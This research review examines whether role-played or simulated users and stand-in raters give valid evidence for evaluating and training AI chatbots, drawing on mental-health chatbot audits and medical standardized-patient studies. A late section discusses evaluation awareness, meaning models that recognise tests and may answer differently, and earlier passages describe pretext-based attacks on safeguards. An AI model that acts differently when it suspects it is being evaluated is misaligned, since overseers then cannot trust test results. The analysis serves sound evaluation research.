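The classifier thus missed 80 conversations with a confirmed risk, so training on real data had not prepared it for all the variety of real language. It caught 456 of the other conversations that the judge flagged, which the psychologists did not review. Even if all 456 involved a real risk, the classifier missed about 15% of the risk conversations that the judge flagged.

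One user explained to Ash a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and colors for how strong the urge was. Later the user wrote only in the code. The classifier did not flag these messages because they contained no explicit reference to self-harm, but Ash interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources. A researcher who had read about the case could write a similar test, but a role-player with ten minutes and a one-paragraph character description is much less likely to invent such a code, since people develop them over time and for their own reasons.

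Ash offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations even though the classifier had failed. The three exceptions all concerned self-injury without suicidal intent. In one, the user typed an ambiguous abbreviation at the end. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline number until two sessions later. In the third, Ash did not mention a hotline while calming a user who felt an urge to self-harm, but the user had received one a week earlier and received it again three days later.

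That third user left positive feedback and wrote that the urge had gone away after the conversation. Stamatis and colleagues still counted the conversation as a failure because they judged it by whether the user received crisis resources. A user and a safety reviewer can therefore sincerely disagree about the same reply. Only the user could report that the urge had passed, while the reviewer was applying a rule meant to protect everyone who might write something similar.

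The three failures are 0.38% of the 800 flagged conversations, the rate Stamatis and colleagues emphasize, and 3.75% of the 80 that involved a confirmed risk and got past the classifier. Neither figure includes conversations the judge overlooked. To look for those, clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations without knowing what the judge or the classifier had decided. They found six that involved risk, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six.

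Stamatis and colleagues found no failures in this sample, and calculate with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of all conversations involve a risk that receives no crisis resources. But only 1% of the sampled conversations involved any risk, so a failure rate of 0.5% would mean that half the people at risk received no crisis resources. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because it rests on only six cases.

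These audit results and the scores on test prompts measure different things. A language model judged 6.2% of Ash's responses to one published set of 30 prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drugs potentially harmful, compared with between 17% and 52% for six general-purpose models. Stamatis and colleagues ran those prompts on the models without any surrounding safeguards and scored what the responses contained. In the audit, they tested Ash with its safeguards and scored whether help had appeared. They did not audit the other six models. The study therefore gives no estimate of how far failure rates differ between acted prompts and real users.

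On two of the four published tests, all the models scored close to 100%, so those tests could no longer distinguish between them. Stamatis and colleagues see a use for test prompts early in development, before there are real conversations to examine, and recommend using audits alongside them.

Four of the audit's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which also helped fund the research of a fifth. The users had opted in to research and may have been more trusting or less distressed than those who declined. The transcripts are withheld for privacy, so outsiders cannot check how the psychologists classified them.

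### The case for simulated patients

An audit can only find a failure after a real person has been exposed to it. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) argue for using simulated patients to find failures earlier. They also object to human role-players, however well they act, because the conversation does not affect a tester in a way that could lead to an actual relapse, a suicide attempt or a decision to abandon treatment. A tester can still report that a reply seemed cold.

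The objection matters because harm in therapy often builds up. One reply that brushes aside someone's worry may do little damage, but a dozen over several sessions may convince the person that nobody can help. Steenstra and colleagues add that no studies in medical training have shown that assessments with standardized patients can detect or predict harm caused by treatment.

Their alternative is a language model connected to a running record of the patient's inner state. The record includes five-point ratings of hopelessness and confidence in one's ability to change, and the program updates it in response to what the AI therapist writes. The researchers created 15 such patients with alcohol use disorder and ran 369 sessions with six AI systems, including ChatGPT and Gemini. Some replies endorsed a patient's delusions or failed to defuse a risk of suicide.

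These failures matter regardless of who wrote the patient's lines, because a reply that endorses a delusion is a poor reply to anyone who has one. The scores for inner states need more caution. A simulated patient, like one played by an actor, has no later outcomes to observe, and a rise in its hopelessness from 2 to 4 is a model's prediction that a person's would rise. Simulation has an advantage over human actors because it makes these predictions explicit, so researchers can compare them with what happens to actual patients. Until they have done so, the method is better suited to finding dangerous replies than to estimating how much harm they cause.

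Researchers can also put a simulated patient through conversations that would be wrong to try on a person, such as giving it the same bad reply a hundred times or having it talk for weeks with a system that nobody has shown to be safe. Audits supply the language that simulations lack, while simulations can explore failures that a company should not wait to find in its logs.

### Attacks without a purpose

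The crowdworkers who attacked Anthropic's models had no use for the answers, so their choices between responses are weak evidence of what would help a real attacker. This probably changes the attacks too. Someone who needs a working answer has a reason to hide their purpose and try again another day, whereas a worker can stop as soon as a response looks bad enough to count. The difference should matter least for insults, which a worker can recognize as easily as someone who means them.

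Researchers know the intent behind an acted attack because they assigned it, whereas in real traffic the wording is genuine but they usually have to guess the intent. Stamatis and colleagues tested how seven models responded to risky questions followed by a brief, innocent-sounding reason for asking. The share of potentially harmful responses rose for six of the models, in one case from 25% to 76%. The reason was a pretext in the test, but a teacher or nurse could give the same reason truthfully, and the transcript would look the same.

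When workers act out attacks to produce preference data, they know that the reason they give for a request is false, and they mark the more informative reply as the more harmful one. A model trained on many such choices could learn to distrust the reason itself, to the detriment of people who give it truthfully. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what share of the people who give such a reason are honest, and researchers cannot estimate that share from role-played data.

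The difference is clearest in questions about self-harm. In one test that Stamatis and colleagues repeated, a scripted user tries over several messages to obtain dangerous information under a pretext. A response fails if it provides enough information to answer the question. All the models did almost perfectly. But a genuine user who persists with such questions may well be in danger rather than trying to defeat a safeguard, and a curt refusal, which would pass the test, might be a bad way to treat that person. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that their test sets cannot fully represent real-world misuse. In their audit they looked for users at risk, not attackers, so it provides no real attacks to compare with the scripted ones.

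### Simulated users and what real conversations teach them

Simulated users exaggerate the agreeableness that some physicians noticed in actors. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) instructed several general-purpose language models to play users of Ash and compared the results with real sessions. The simulated users were unrealistically compliant and showed too many signs of good mental health. As a result, the chatbots they talked to made fewer mistakes than they make with people. For example, a chatbot can't mishandle a rejection if the user accepts every suggestion.

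Compliance can also inflate scores directly. Zhu and colleagues ran a second test on a public collection of conversations in which people complete practical tasks. The scoring software counted a task as successful if the simulated user completed the conversation, and did not check the answers against the database. The same system scored a 98% success rate with a simulated user trained by simple imitation and 93% with a more realistic version. The researchers suggest that the lower figure may be more accurate.

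To make simulated users more realistic, Zhu and colleagues first trained a model to imitate the users in up to 160,000 real Ash sessions. They then trained a second model to tell simulated sessions from real ones. Wherever a simulated user's message revealed that the session was simulated, they generated eight alternatives and trained the simulator to prefer the one the second model rated most realistic. They repeated this three times. At the start, team members shown a real and a simulated session side by side picked the real one 67% of the time. By the end, they picked it 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

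The researchers also tested whether they could use simulated sessions to predict which of 14 versions of the chatbot would do badly with real users. A language model counted the mistakes in each version's simulated and real sessions. For models that had only been told to play a user, the correlation between the two counts was between 0.48 and 0.63. Imitating real users brought the overall rate of mistakes close to the real one, but the correlation was still only 0.53. It rose to 0.82 after the second round of refinement and was 0.78 after the third.

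A simulator can therefore estimate chatbots' average failure rate accurately and still be poor at identifying which one fails most. The same distinction mattered for the bus systems, and anyone choosing between two models needs the ranking. The improvement is promising but imprecisely measured, because with 14 chatbots a correlation of 0.82 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.94. Most of the authors work for Slingshot AI, and the main results concern the company's own product.

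Better prediction is useful for testing, but the value of a more realistic simulated user for training depends on whether it leads to a better assistant. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* describes an experiment on this question. The researchers trained copies of one small language model through conversations with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulated user was a language model instructed to behave like a person, and another had learned to imitate the users in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a free public chatbot.

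In the main test, 283 people each worked on a piece of writing with two assistants at once and chose the better reply at every turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the original, untrained assistant 51% of the time, so the training produced no improvement that people could detect. They preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat imitator to the original 58% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing model 57% of the time.

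The role-play-trained assistant scored 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with the simulated user from its training, up from 68.5 for the original assistant, with language models as graders. It scored only 72.9 with the WildChat imitator. The assistant trained with the imitator scored 88.7 with the simulated user and 82.5 with the imitator. Role-play training had prepared the first assistant mainly for tidy, cooperative users. People phrase things confusingly, leave out steps and get frustrated, and the imitator reproduced some of their habits, such as being ambiguous and withholding information.

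The researchers tried to improve the role-playing model by giving it personalities, such as an impatient user who wants fast answers, and, in another version, by starting each conversation with a real user's first message. Both changes produced better assistants than plain role-play, but neither matched the imitator. Using a larger and more capable model to play the user brought no clear gain. A larger model did help the imitator, presumably because it could reproduce more of the variety in real messages. A more capable role-player may only write more fluently, and a lack of fluency wasn't what made it differ from real users.

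The gains depended on the task. On requests taken from WildChat, the two assistants differed most in creative writing, role-play and editing, where a good result depends on what the user wants, which they may work out along the way. The assistants did not differ significantly in mathematics or programming. The user's manner matters less when a problem has one right answer, so acted requests are probably safest for those tasks.

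Even in this experiment, the people who made the final judgment were paid participants rather than entirely genuine users. To make the writing task feel more like their own, the researchers let them pick one from a list, such as writing a blog post about learning a language as an adult, and asked them beforehand who their readers would be. The requests from WildChat were genuine, but language models graded the replies. The experiment is good evidence that real conversations are better for training than role-played ones, but it doesn't show how large the advantage would be for people who had something to write before the study began.

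## How clinicians and AI models respond when the other party is acting

A role-player could write exactly what a genuine user would write and still get a different reply if whoever answers can tell that the need isn't real. Raters would then compare replies that genuine users never see. Clinicians face the same situation when actors come to them as patients, and researchers have recorded the same clinicians with both actors and real patients.

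### How someone becomes a standardized patient

The neurologist Howard Barrows introduced standardized patients in the 1960s. A team writes a case with symptoms, a medical history and personal background, then trains people to perform it, so that differences between consultations come from the clinician.

The training can be thorough. For *Irrational Use of Medicine in the Treatment of Presumptive Asthma* (2022), researchers in rural China worked with lung specialists to adapt a script from an earlier Indian study, then spent about two weeks training five local women to perform it. A hospital first examined the women to rule out symptoms of their own that could mislead a clinician. The women also learned set phrases for refusing invasive procedures.

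Researchers disagree about who makes the best actor. *Using Unannounced Standardized Patients to Assess the Quality of Tuberculosis Care* (2025), a study in Pakistan, avoided professional performers so that the encounters would look ordinary. The researchers trained 32 members of the public over two months, kept 23, and assigned roles based on their performance in dry runs. *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine* (2024), a study of Chinese online clinics, recruited college students but excluded medical students because their knowledge might have influenced the doctor's diagnosis and treatment.

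Checks on the performance vary more. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (2009), a systematic review, covers six reports that used standardized patients. Experts reviewed the scripts in four of them. Three of the six used experienced actors and a published training protocol. In another, researchers gave graduate students four hours of training, tried out one of their roles on a pharmacist, and compared how the students filled in their checklists for four videotaped encounters. The other two did not describe the training in detail. Some programs keep checking after the visits begin. For example, the actors in *Unannounced standardized patients* (2014) received regular feedback to keep their observations accurate and consistent.

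None of the AI datasets described earlier came from workers prepared in this way. The acting in the medical studies was therefore better rehearsed than the acting in most preference data, and clinicians might more easily spot a crowdworker improvising as a patient.

### How often clinicians notice

In an exam or a training course, the clinician knows that the patient is an actor. *What is in the toolkit (and what are the tools)?* (Cox and Fritz, 2022) recommends unannounced visits to make the encounter as realistic as possible while the researchers control the patient's side.

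Clinicians who receive unannounced visits from actors may still know about the study. In *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020) sent actors to 22 primary care practices in New Jersey, where 59 of 64 clinicians had volunteered to take part. The volunteers had reason to expect an actor at some point, but each visitor was much more likely to be a real patient.

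In studies that measured detection, clinicians seldom identified the actors. Three reports in the 2009 review gave a detection rate of 3%. In the Chinese telemedicine study, no doctor voiced suspicion, so the researchers recorded a rate of zero. Because that rate counts only voiced suspicion, it would miss doctors who had doubts but politely carried on. Consultations by phone or computer also offer fewer cues than those in person.

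If detection is rare, it can't distort a study's averages much. Suppose clinicians ask 50% of the recommended questions when they believe the patient is genuine and 70% when they recognize an actor. If they detect the actor in 3% of visits, the study's average would be 50.6% instead of 50%. If they detect the actor in 20%, it would be 54%. Low detection also makes it hard to learn whether recognition changes a clinician's conduct, because at a 3% rate a study of 100 visits would have only three detected ones to compare with the rest. Consultations in which the clinician knows about the actor from the start provide better evidence of whether that knowledge changes conduct.

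### What unannounced visits measure well

Unannounced visits are especially useful for studying the know-do gap, the difference between what clinicians know they should do and what they do. Researchers can ask a clinician how they would handle a described case, then send an actor with the same complaint. A clinician who describes a full examination may skip most of it in a busy clinic. Because the clinician believes the actor is a patient, the visit shows how they ordinarily work.

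*The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases* (2022) includes 97 visits to rural Chinese clinicians by actors who reported symptoms of diabetes. The clinicians carried out an average of five of the 29 recommended questions and examinations (17%), and 30% of the nine essential ones. Of the 92 who gave a diagnosis, 80% correctly said diabetes, but only 34% of the 94 who proposed a treatment got it fully right. The diagnosis was correct more often in township health centers (94%) than in village clinics (66%).

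Schwartz and colleagues used actors partly because medical records do not always show meaningful differences between physicians, and partly to check whether clinicians' notes matched what had happened. A record may omit a question the clinician asked or include an examination that never took place, whereas an actor witnesses the visit and knows which questions to listen for.

None of these measurements requires the actor to be ill. A healthy person can report that the clinician asked five questions and recommended the wrong drug. Similarly, a role-player can reliably report whether a chatbot asked how long the insomnia had lasted or mentioned a crisis line. But an actor's accuracy on such a checklist doesn't show which of two replies a patient would prefer.

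Cox and Fritz also point out that a consultation with an actor cannot show how communication affects a patient's health, and that it leaves out the long relationship many patients have with their doctor. The second limit applies to AI systems too. Someone who has confided in the same chatbot for months may get and want different replies than a role-player who has just started a conversation.

### Performing for an assessor

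When clinicians know that a patient is an actor, they may show what they think the assessor wants to see. *Using conversation analysis to inform role play and simulated interaction* (Pilnick, Trusson and colleagues, 2018) reviews research that compares real and acted conversations line by line. In the clearest example, police officers in assessed role-plays invited suspects to call them by their first names, which satisfied a recommendation to establish rapport, but officers in real interviews did not. Studies of general practitioners likewise suggest that they exaggerate their empathy when assessed.

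Simulated patients also change the conversation. In one comparison that Pilnick and colleagues describe, real surgical patients explained their symptoms as part of a longer story that included earlier illnesses and how they had come to see the surgeon. Simulated patients presented the symptoms as strange and new, as if no other doctor had referred them. In another comparison, simulated patients dominated the conversation more than real patients would, and ended it themselves. Medical students who had met both found that real patients volunteered information more readily, and admitted preparing less for the simulated ones.

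These observations make it hard to attribute differences between acted and real consultations to the clinician alone. A surgeon who asks an actor more questions may be showing off, or may need the history that a real patient would have supplied unprompted. Likewise, a chatbot that asks role-players more follow-up questions than it asks genuine users may have detected the acting, or may just be missing information.

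Pilnick and colleagues want researchers to study real conversations closely and teach actors what patients in that setting tend to do, rather than stop using actors in training. One group of educators they discuss cares less about realism because they think an exercise should give students a chance to practice, even if no patient would behave that way. That is reasonable for a course, but preference data need to be realistic because a model trained on them has to answer the people the actors represent.

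### The closest tests of transfer

The most direct comparisons come from motivational interviewing, a style of counseling that helps people resolve mixed feelings about changing their behavior. The counselor draws out the client's own reasons for change rather than lecturing. Researchers call statements in favor of change "change talk", such as a smoker saying they want to see their grandchildren grow up, and statements against it "sustain talk".

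Motivational interviewing suits this kind of research because trained coders can use the same manual to score recorded sessions with real clients and with actors. The scores usually cover adherence (whether the counselor used the method) and competence (how well they used it).

In 2013, Decker and colleagues compared 91 clinicians' scores from role-played and real sessions. The correlations were between .05 and .27, so role-play scores accounted for at most about 7% of the variation in scores with real clients. The two types of session also agreed poorly on which clinicians had reached an acceptable standard. On average, the clinicians followed the method better with actors, by 0.36 of a standard deviation on one measure and 0.42 on another.

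In 2014, Imel and colleagues found a stronger relationship in 826 sessions from 189 therapists. The average correlation for adherence was about .4, but ranged from .04 to .75 depending on what the coders measured. A therapist's scores varied much less from one actor to another than from one real patient to another. The actors were consistent, as they were trained to be, but this removed much of the variation between patients that therapists normally have to cope with.

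*Clinician motivational interviewing skills in ‘simulated’ and ‘real-life’ consultations differ* (Bard, 2023) extended the comparison to Swedish vets who advise dairy farmers on herd health. Half of the 36 vets recorded their consultations before a course in motivational interviewing and half after it. Each vet took three phone calls from actors playing, for instance, a farm manager whose cows had udder infections. The actors improvised from a description of the farm, with instructions to start out undecided about making changes. The vets also recorded 170 visits to their own clients.

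| Measure | With actors | With real clients |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out reasons for change (1–5) | 2.63 | 1.58 |
| Partnership (1–5) | 3.12 | 2.05 |
| Empathy (1–5) | 2.95 | 2.27 |
| Attempts to seek collaboration | 2.82 | 0.62 |
| Questions asked | 9.84 | 15.46 |
| Times the vet gave information | 12.45 | 17.10 |
| Simple reflections of what the client said | 2.53 | 5.61 |

The vets' overall ratings for following the method were higher with actors than with real clients, by more than a point out of five for partnership and for drawing out reasons. But they reflected back what real clients had said twice as often as they did with actors, and tried to persuade both groups about as much. Bard suggests that the vets' questions on real farms were mainly aimed at getting information, since the vets scored low on drawing out the farmer's own reasons for change.

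Acting was only one of several differences between the settings. Each call with an actor covered one problem, while a farm visit could involve several, with animals and work nearby. The vets knew their real clients and may have been in the habit of telling them what to do. They also talked to someone of their own gender in 81% of the acted consultations and 44% of the real ones, and earlier research links same-gender pairs with more equal conversations. The coders did not know who was speaking, but they had probably heard the same three invented farm problems often enough to recognize an acted call. The study therefore shows how much scores can differ in practice, but not how much of the difference is due to acting.

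### Similar rankings, different scores

Bard also tested whether vets' performance with actors predicted their performance on real farms. The researchers sorted the vets into untrained vets, who all had poor skills, and trained vets with poor, near-moderate or moderate skills. They did this once using the acted calls and once using the farm visits, and only five of the 36 vets changed groups.

That agreement is less impressive than it sounds. All 18 untrained vets fell into the same group both times, so the five who moved were among the 18 trained ones. Thirteen trained vets stayed in the same group, compared with about six expected by chance given the group sizes. The researchers had also set lower thresholds for the farm visits, because otherwise too few vets would have reached the higher groups. A manager could use the acted calls to find the vets who most needed coaching, but would be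 wrong to expect vets to score as high on a farm as they did with an actor.

Vets' performance in the acted calls did predict how much change talk real clients produced. Farmers whose vets had reached the moderate group with actors produced 1.55 times as much change talk as farmers with untrained vets. When the researchers grouped the vets by their farm visits instead, the figure was 1.48. The acted calls' similar result is striking because the farm-visit scores came from the same conversations in which the coders counted the change talk.

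This result calls for caution because each moderate group contained only six vets and the overall differences among the four groups narrowly missed statistical significance. Change talk also did not increase as a share of all talk for and against change, so the better vets may have got farmers to talk more about both sides of the decision. Still, the result contradicts the view that performance with an actor is unrelated to performance elsewhere.

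Another study in the review by Pilnick and colleagues supports a more favorable view. It assessed health professionals from several occupations on a communication course, some with standardized patients and some with real ones. Communication improved in all but one of the training groups, and the skills participants used with actors did not differ significantly from those they used with patients. The researchers took this to suggest that skills learned in simulation carry over to practice.

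A nonsignificant difference may mean that the settings are alike or that the study was too small to tell them apart. The difference is also between group averages, whereas Decker and colleagues asked whether the same individuals did well in both settings. Suppose one clinician scores 4 with actors and 2 with patients, and another does the reverse. The average is 3 in both settings, but anyone who used the scores with actors to choose the better clinician for patients would choose wrongly. The training study's finding about average skills and the weak correlations can therefore both be correct.

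### How much of the weak correlation is noise

A low correlation between clinicians' scores in acted and real sessions could reflect unreliable measurement rather than a difference in how clinicians behave with actors. If each score is an unreliable measure of a clinician's skill, the scores will correlate poorly even if that skill is the same in both settings. A single session is a small sample, coders make mistakes, and a clinician's performance varies from day to day.

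Statisticians have a standard correction for this. They describe the reliability of a score as the share of its variation that comes from stable differences between people, from 0 to 1, and estimate the correlation that perfectly reliable scores would have shown:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability in role-play × reliability in real sessions)

If the reliability is .6 for one type of session and .7 for the other, the square root of their product is about .65. Dividing by that raises the highest correlation that Decker and colleagues found from .27 to about .42. These reliabilities are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. With reliabilities of .3 and .4, the corrected correlation would be .78. Decker and colleagues' lowest correlation, .05, stays below .1 with reliabilities of .6 and .7, so noise of that size cannot explain every weak result.

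Agreement between coders alone can overstate reliability, because two coders can give the same score to a session that was unusual for the clinician. Bard's coders agreed fairly well to very well, depending on the measure, but reliability here also has to account for differences between a clinician's sessions.

Clients account for much of that difference. A therapist whose real client arrives angry and leaves early may score lower than an equally skilled colleague whose client came ready to change. A client who has already decided to quit smoking gives the therapist little chance to draw out reasons for quitting. Actors are usually told to show the right amount of ambivalence. The pessimistic reading of the correlations therefore needs to be checked against how well a clinician's score with one real client predicts their score with another. If that correlation were only .5, a correlation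 of .4 between actors and real clients would be close to the best any single session could achieve.

The correction helps researchers estimate how closely two underlying skills are related, but it does not help an examiner who has watched only one session. Using more actors and more sessions would average out the noise, but it would not remove the tendency to perform better for an actor, just as averaging ratings does not remove an error that all raters share.

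### Tests, acting and language models

A chatbot has only the text of the conversation and whatever instructions and tools the developer has supplied, so acting can change its reply only through these. Unlike a clinician, it cannot see a role-player's face or recognize an actor from a previous exam.

A model might respond differently to role-played users because of evaluation awareness, its recognition that it is probably being tested rather than used. Some recent models remark in their written reasoning that a situation looks like a test. Such a remark is evidence of recognition, but the model might have given the same answer anyway. To find out whether recognition affects the answer, researchers have to vary the signs of a test, keep the request the same, and compare the answers. A model may also notice a test without remarking on it, just as a doctor may suspect that a patient is an actor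 without saying so. Asking the model directly can make it seem more aware than it was, because the question itself suggests that the conversation may be a test.

The features that make a conversation look like a test differ from those that suggest the user is acting. A multiple-choice question with four lettered options looks like a test, even when a student has pasted it from their homework. An invented company name or a dilemma that supplies every relevant fact might also look like one. A role-played conversation about grief may have none of these features. The acting could instead show in a bereavement announced in the opening line, tidy sentences from someone who says they haven't slept, or a user's grateful acceptance of every suggestion. A model could be very good at recognizing exam questions and still treat this user as genuine, so a developer could not infer from a high detection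 rate on standard tests how often the model recognizes role-players. Similarly, making a test look less like an exam may leave the acting as obvious as before.

A model can also respond differently to a role-player without recognizing that the user is acting. Stamatis and colleagues found that pretexts changed how often chatbots answered badly, and Zhu and colleagues found the same for compliant simulated users. Neither result requires the model to suspect a test. Evaluation awareness might add to these effects, but a developer who ruled it out would still have to check whether the role-players wrote like genuine users.

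If a chatbot responds differently to role-players than to genuine users, the preference data will differ even if every rater judges perfectly. Suppose a chatbot answers a genuine mourner's short, indirect messages with a list of sleep tips half the time and with a listening reply the other half. If it draws two replies independently, 50% of pairs will contain one of each. Now suppose a role-player states the bereavement clearly at the start, and the chatbot offers the tips only 10% of the time. Only 18% of pairs would then be mixed, so fewer comparisons would bear on the choice between tips and listening. In most of the others, the rater would be choosing between two listening replies, perhaps on length or phrasing.

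The reward model could still learn from the 180 mixed pairs that mourners prefer to be heard. But all of those pairs would come from conversations in which the user had made the loss obvious, where training the chatbot on that preference is least useful.

It is harder to predict how a model will respond to acting than how a clinician will. Most of the evidence suggests that clinicians become more attentive when they know about an actor, because they have an audience to impress. A model's response depends on its training. It might answer more carefully if it has learned to associate artificial conversations with grading, or more freely if it treats the exchange as fiction. Two models could respond in opposite ways, and role-players' conversations could then reverse their ranking, as the acted calls did with two of the Pittsburgh bus systems.

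Doctors' low detection rates are weak evidence that AI models would also fail to notice acting. A doctor sees only an occasional actor among hundreds of patients, and so gets little practice at telling them apart. A language model may have learned from many thousands of conversations written by crowdworkers or other models, some of them from public datasets. It could pick up patterns that distinguish these conversations from ordinary use, even if no one intended to teach it the difference.

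## Whether stand-in raters judge as patients do

Even when the conversation and both replies are genuine, a stand-in may prefer a different reply than the actual user would. Medicine has the most evidence on this because medical researchers have long used analogue patients, who watch a recorded consultation, imagine being the patient, and judge the doctor, much as a contractor judges a stranger's conversation with a chatbot.

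There are good reasons to use such viewers. Researchers cannot ethically ask a doctor to be cold to people with cancer, but they can film actors in a cold and a warm version of the same consultation. Many viewers can rate one recording, whereas a real visit has only one patient. Patients' ratings of their own doctors also tend to cluster at the top of the scale (a ceiling effect), so they don't separate good care from better care.

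### Thirty years of imagined patients

A systematic review by van Vliet, van der Wall and colleagues (2012), *The Validity of Using Analogue Patients in Practitioner–Patient Communication Research*, covers 34 studies published since 1982. Only four showed viewers a real patient. Sixteen used scripted scenes, and 14 used recordings of clinicians or students with standardized patients, so most viewers were imagining themselves as someone who was only playing a patient. In 13 studies, the viewers were university students from outside medicine.

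In the 20 studies with suitable data, viewers gave an average rating of 54.28 on a scale from 0 to 100. An earlier meta-analysis had found an average of 80 for patients' satisfaction with their own care. Van Vliet and colleagues point out that viewers' ratings are less prone to the ceiling effect often seen in patients' ratings. But the comparison may exaggerate how strict viewers are, because the two groups judged different consultations. Several scripts deliberately included a controlling or distant doctor, and a low rating for that doctor was a sign that the script had worked.

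Viewers mostly liked what patients in other research had said they liked. Both groups valued doctors who listened, showed concern, explained things and took the patient's view into account. Research with each group also suggests that this style may suit purely physical complaints less well.

Stand-in raters and patients disagreed mainly about information given with bad news. In one of the reviewed studies, 527 undergraduates watched medical students tell a woman that she had HIV. The viewers disliked the exchange of information, whereas real patients mostly value it. The study's researchers suspected that viewers pay more attention to the person delivering the news than to fears of their own. Van Vliet and colleagues note, however, that patients often report getting too much information in these conversations.

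One study of students watching other students cannot settle whether stand-in raters judge as patients do. But a disagreement of this kind would affect the choice between the two replies to the mourner. An observer may find a list of sleep tips cold because of how it sounds in the conversation, while the mourner, awake at three in the morning, may want at least one thing to try.

The broad agreement is also weakened by coming from comparisons between separate bodies of research. None of the 34 studies had patients and viewers rate the same consultations on the same outcome. Two came close by comparing viewers' impressions of silent video with the satisfaction of the patients who had been there. In one, patients were more satisfied with nurses whom four viewers had found caring and unhurried. In the other, 12 students' ratings of how positive doctors seemed in 20-second clips were unrelated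 to the patients' satisfaction. Van Vliet and colleagues suggest that age could explain the second result, since the viewers were students and the patients were elderly. Twenty seconds of silent video may also have given the students too little information.

### The same visits, rated by both groups

Hartigan, Hall and colleagues (2013) made the missing comparison soon afterward in *Can naive viewers put themselves in the patients' shoes?* They used recordings of 46 visits to physicians, after which the patients had filled in a 15-item satisfaction scale. They asked 216 untrained viewers to watch the recordings in the role of the patient and answer the same questions.

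Patients gave an average rating of 5.8 on a scale from 1 to 6, and viewers gave 4.0, which convert to 96 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. The gap is wider than the one in the review, and this time a difference in the doctors cannot explain it.

The correlation between patients' and viewers' ratings was 0.29, just at the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Hartigan and colleagues left out the patients who had given a perfect score, it rose to 0.65. A correlation can be turned into a rough statement about pairs, which is closer to what preference data record. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the probability that the two groups put a random pair of visits in the same order is

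P(same order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

The formula gives about 59% for a correlation of 0.29 and 73% for 0.65, where guessing would give 50%. These figures are approximate because scores that average 5.8 out of 6 do not follow a bell curve.

The rise to 0.65 has two possible explanations. A patient who gives every item the top mark may have had a good visit or a superb one, and the scale records both as a 6. Viewers could then correctly judge which visit was better without raising the correlation. Alternatively, the delighted patients may have valued something the recording does not show, such as ten years with the same doctor. In that case, leaving them out removes the patients whom viewers understand least. The higher correlation is also imprecise, since its reported significance level implies that only about 20 patients remained. The true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.85.

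Viewers did better than patients in one respect, because the viewers' satisfaction better predicted trained coders' scores for how patient-centered each physician was. Hartigan and colleagues count this in favor of the method, and it is an advantage for measuring communication skills as coders define them. But viewers and coders were both watching from outside, so they may have agreed because they saw and missed the same things.

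A single viewer was an unreliable judge. The average of four viewers had a reliability of 0.70, which implies about 0.37 for one viewer and 0.82 for eight by the standard formula for averaging raters. Many preference datasets rely on one person's choice for each comparison, as Anthropic's helpfulness data did. A reward model can average out some of the noise over thousands of similar comparisons, but a developer learns little from one contractor's choice about one conversation.

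The 46 visits also differ from preference data because each patient rated only one visit. Some people give high marks to everyone, which lowers the correlation even if viewers understand the doctors perfectly. When a user compares two replies to the same message, the user's generosity applies to both, so it doesn't affect the choice. Viewers might therefore predict a patient's choice between two versions of a consultation better than a correlation of 0.29 suggests. Hartigan and colleagues could not test this because a patient cannot have the same appointment twice. The closest evidence comes from Chu and colleagues' study of search conversations, in which observers correctly ranked 71% of the pairs that the same user had graded differently.

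### A lower score and the same order

An average does not show how a group ranks the individual doctors, so a gap of almost two points between averages on a six-point scale does not prove that viewers cannot stand in for patients. In the invented example below, the patients' average is 5.8 and two panels of viewers each average 4.0, as in the study.

| Doctor | Patients | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
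| A | 6.0 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| B | 5.9 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| C | 5.7 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| D | 5.6 | 3.4 | 4.6 |

Both panels are equally harsh on average, but Panel 1 ranks the doctors exactly as the patients do, while Panel 2 ranks them in reverse. A hospital could therefore rely on Panel 1 to choose its best communicator, but if it used Panel 2, it would choose the doctor patients rank lowest.

Preference data record only the order in which raters rank replies, so harshness that applies equally to every reply does not affect them. The level of the ratings matters when a developer is deciding whether replies are good enough to release. A system that observers rate 4.0 on average could be one that its users would rate 5.8, or one they would rate much lower.

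### Whether having been ill changes the judgment

If the gap comes from a lack of experience, developers could narrow it by hiring people who have been through the situation. For the mourner's conversation, they would look for contractors who have lost a parent. Medical researchers have tried this by showing the same recordings to healthy people and to people who have had the disease.

Two breast cancer studies in the 2012 review compared patients' views of a doctor with those of stand-ins. One compared 123 survivors with 87 healthy women, and the other compared 113 women who had been treated for breast cancer with 48 of their relatives and friends. In both, the groups' views overlapped enough for the researchers to combine them.

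In *Analogue patients' self-reported engagement and psychophysiological arousal in a video-vignettes design*, Visser, Tollenaar and colleagues (2016) showed 22 cancer patients and survivors and 24 people who had never had cancer a six-minute scene in which a surgeon tells a patient about advanced cancer of the esophagus. On a questionnaire about how absorbed they were in the scene, the patients and survivors averaged 5.4 out of 7 and the others 4.6. The patients and survivors also had a larger rise in blood pressure, but skin conductance, heart rate and cortisol, a stress hormone, did not differ significantly between the groups.

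The group with cancer was 14 years older on average, and the differences in engagement and blood pressure were no longer significant once Visser and colleagues adjusted for age. They conclude that both groups are equally engaged. The data don't firmly support that, because a study of 46 people could reliably detect only a large difference, and age was not a significant predictor either in the adjusted analysis of the questionnaire. Equal engagement also wouldn't show that the groups judge alike, since two people can be equally moved by a scene and disagree about what the surgeon should have said.

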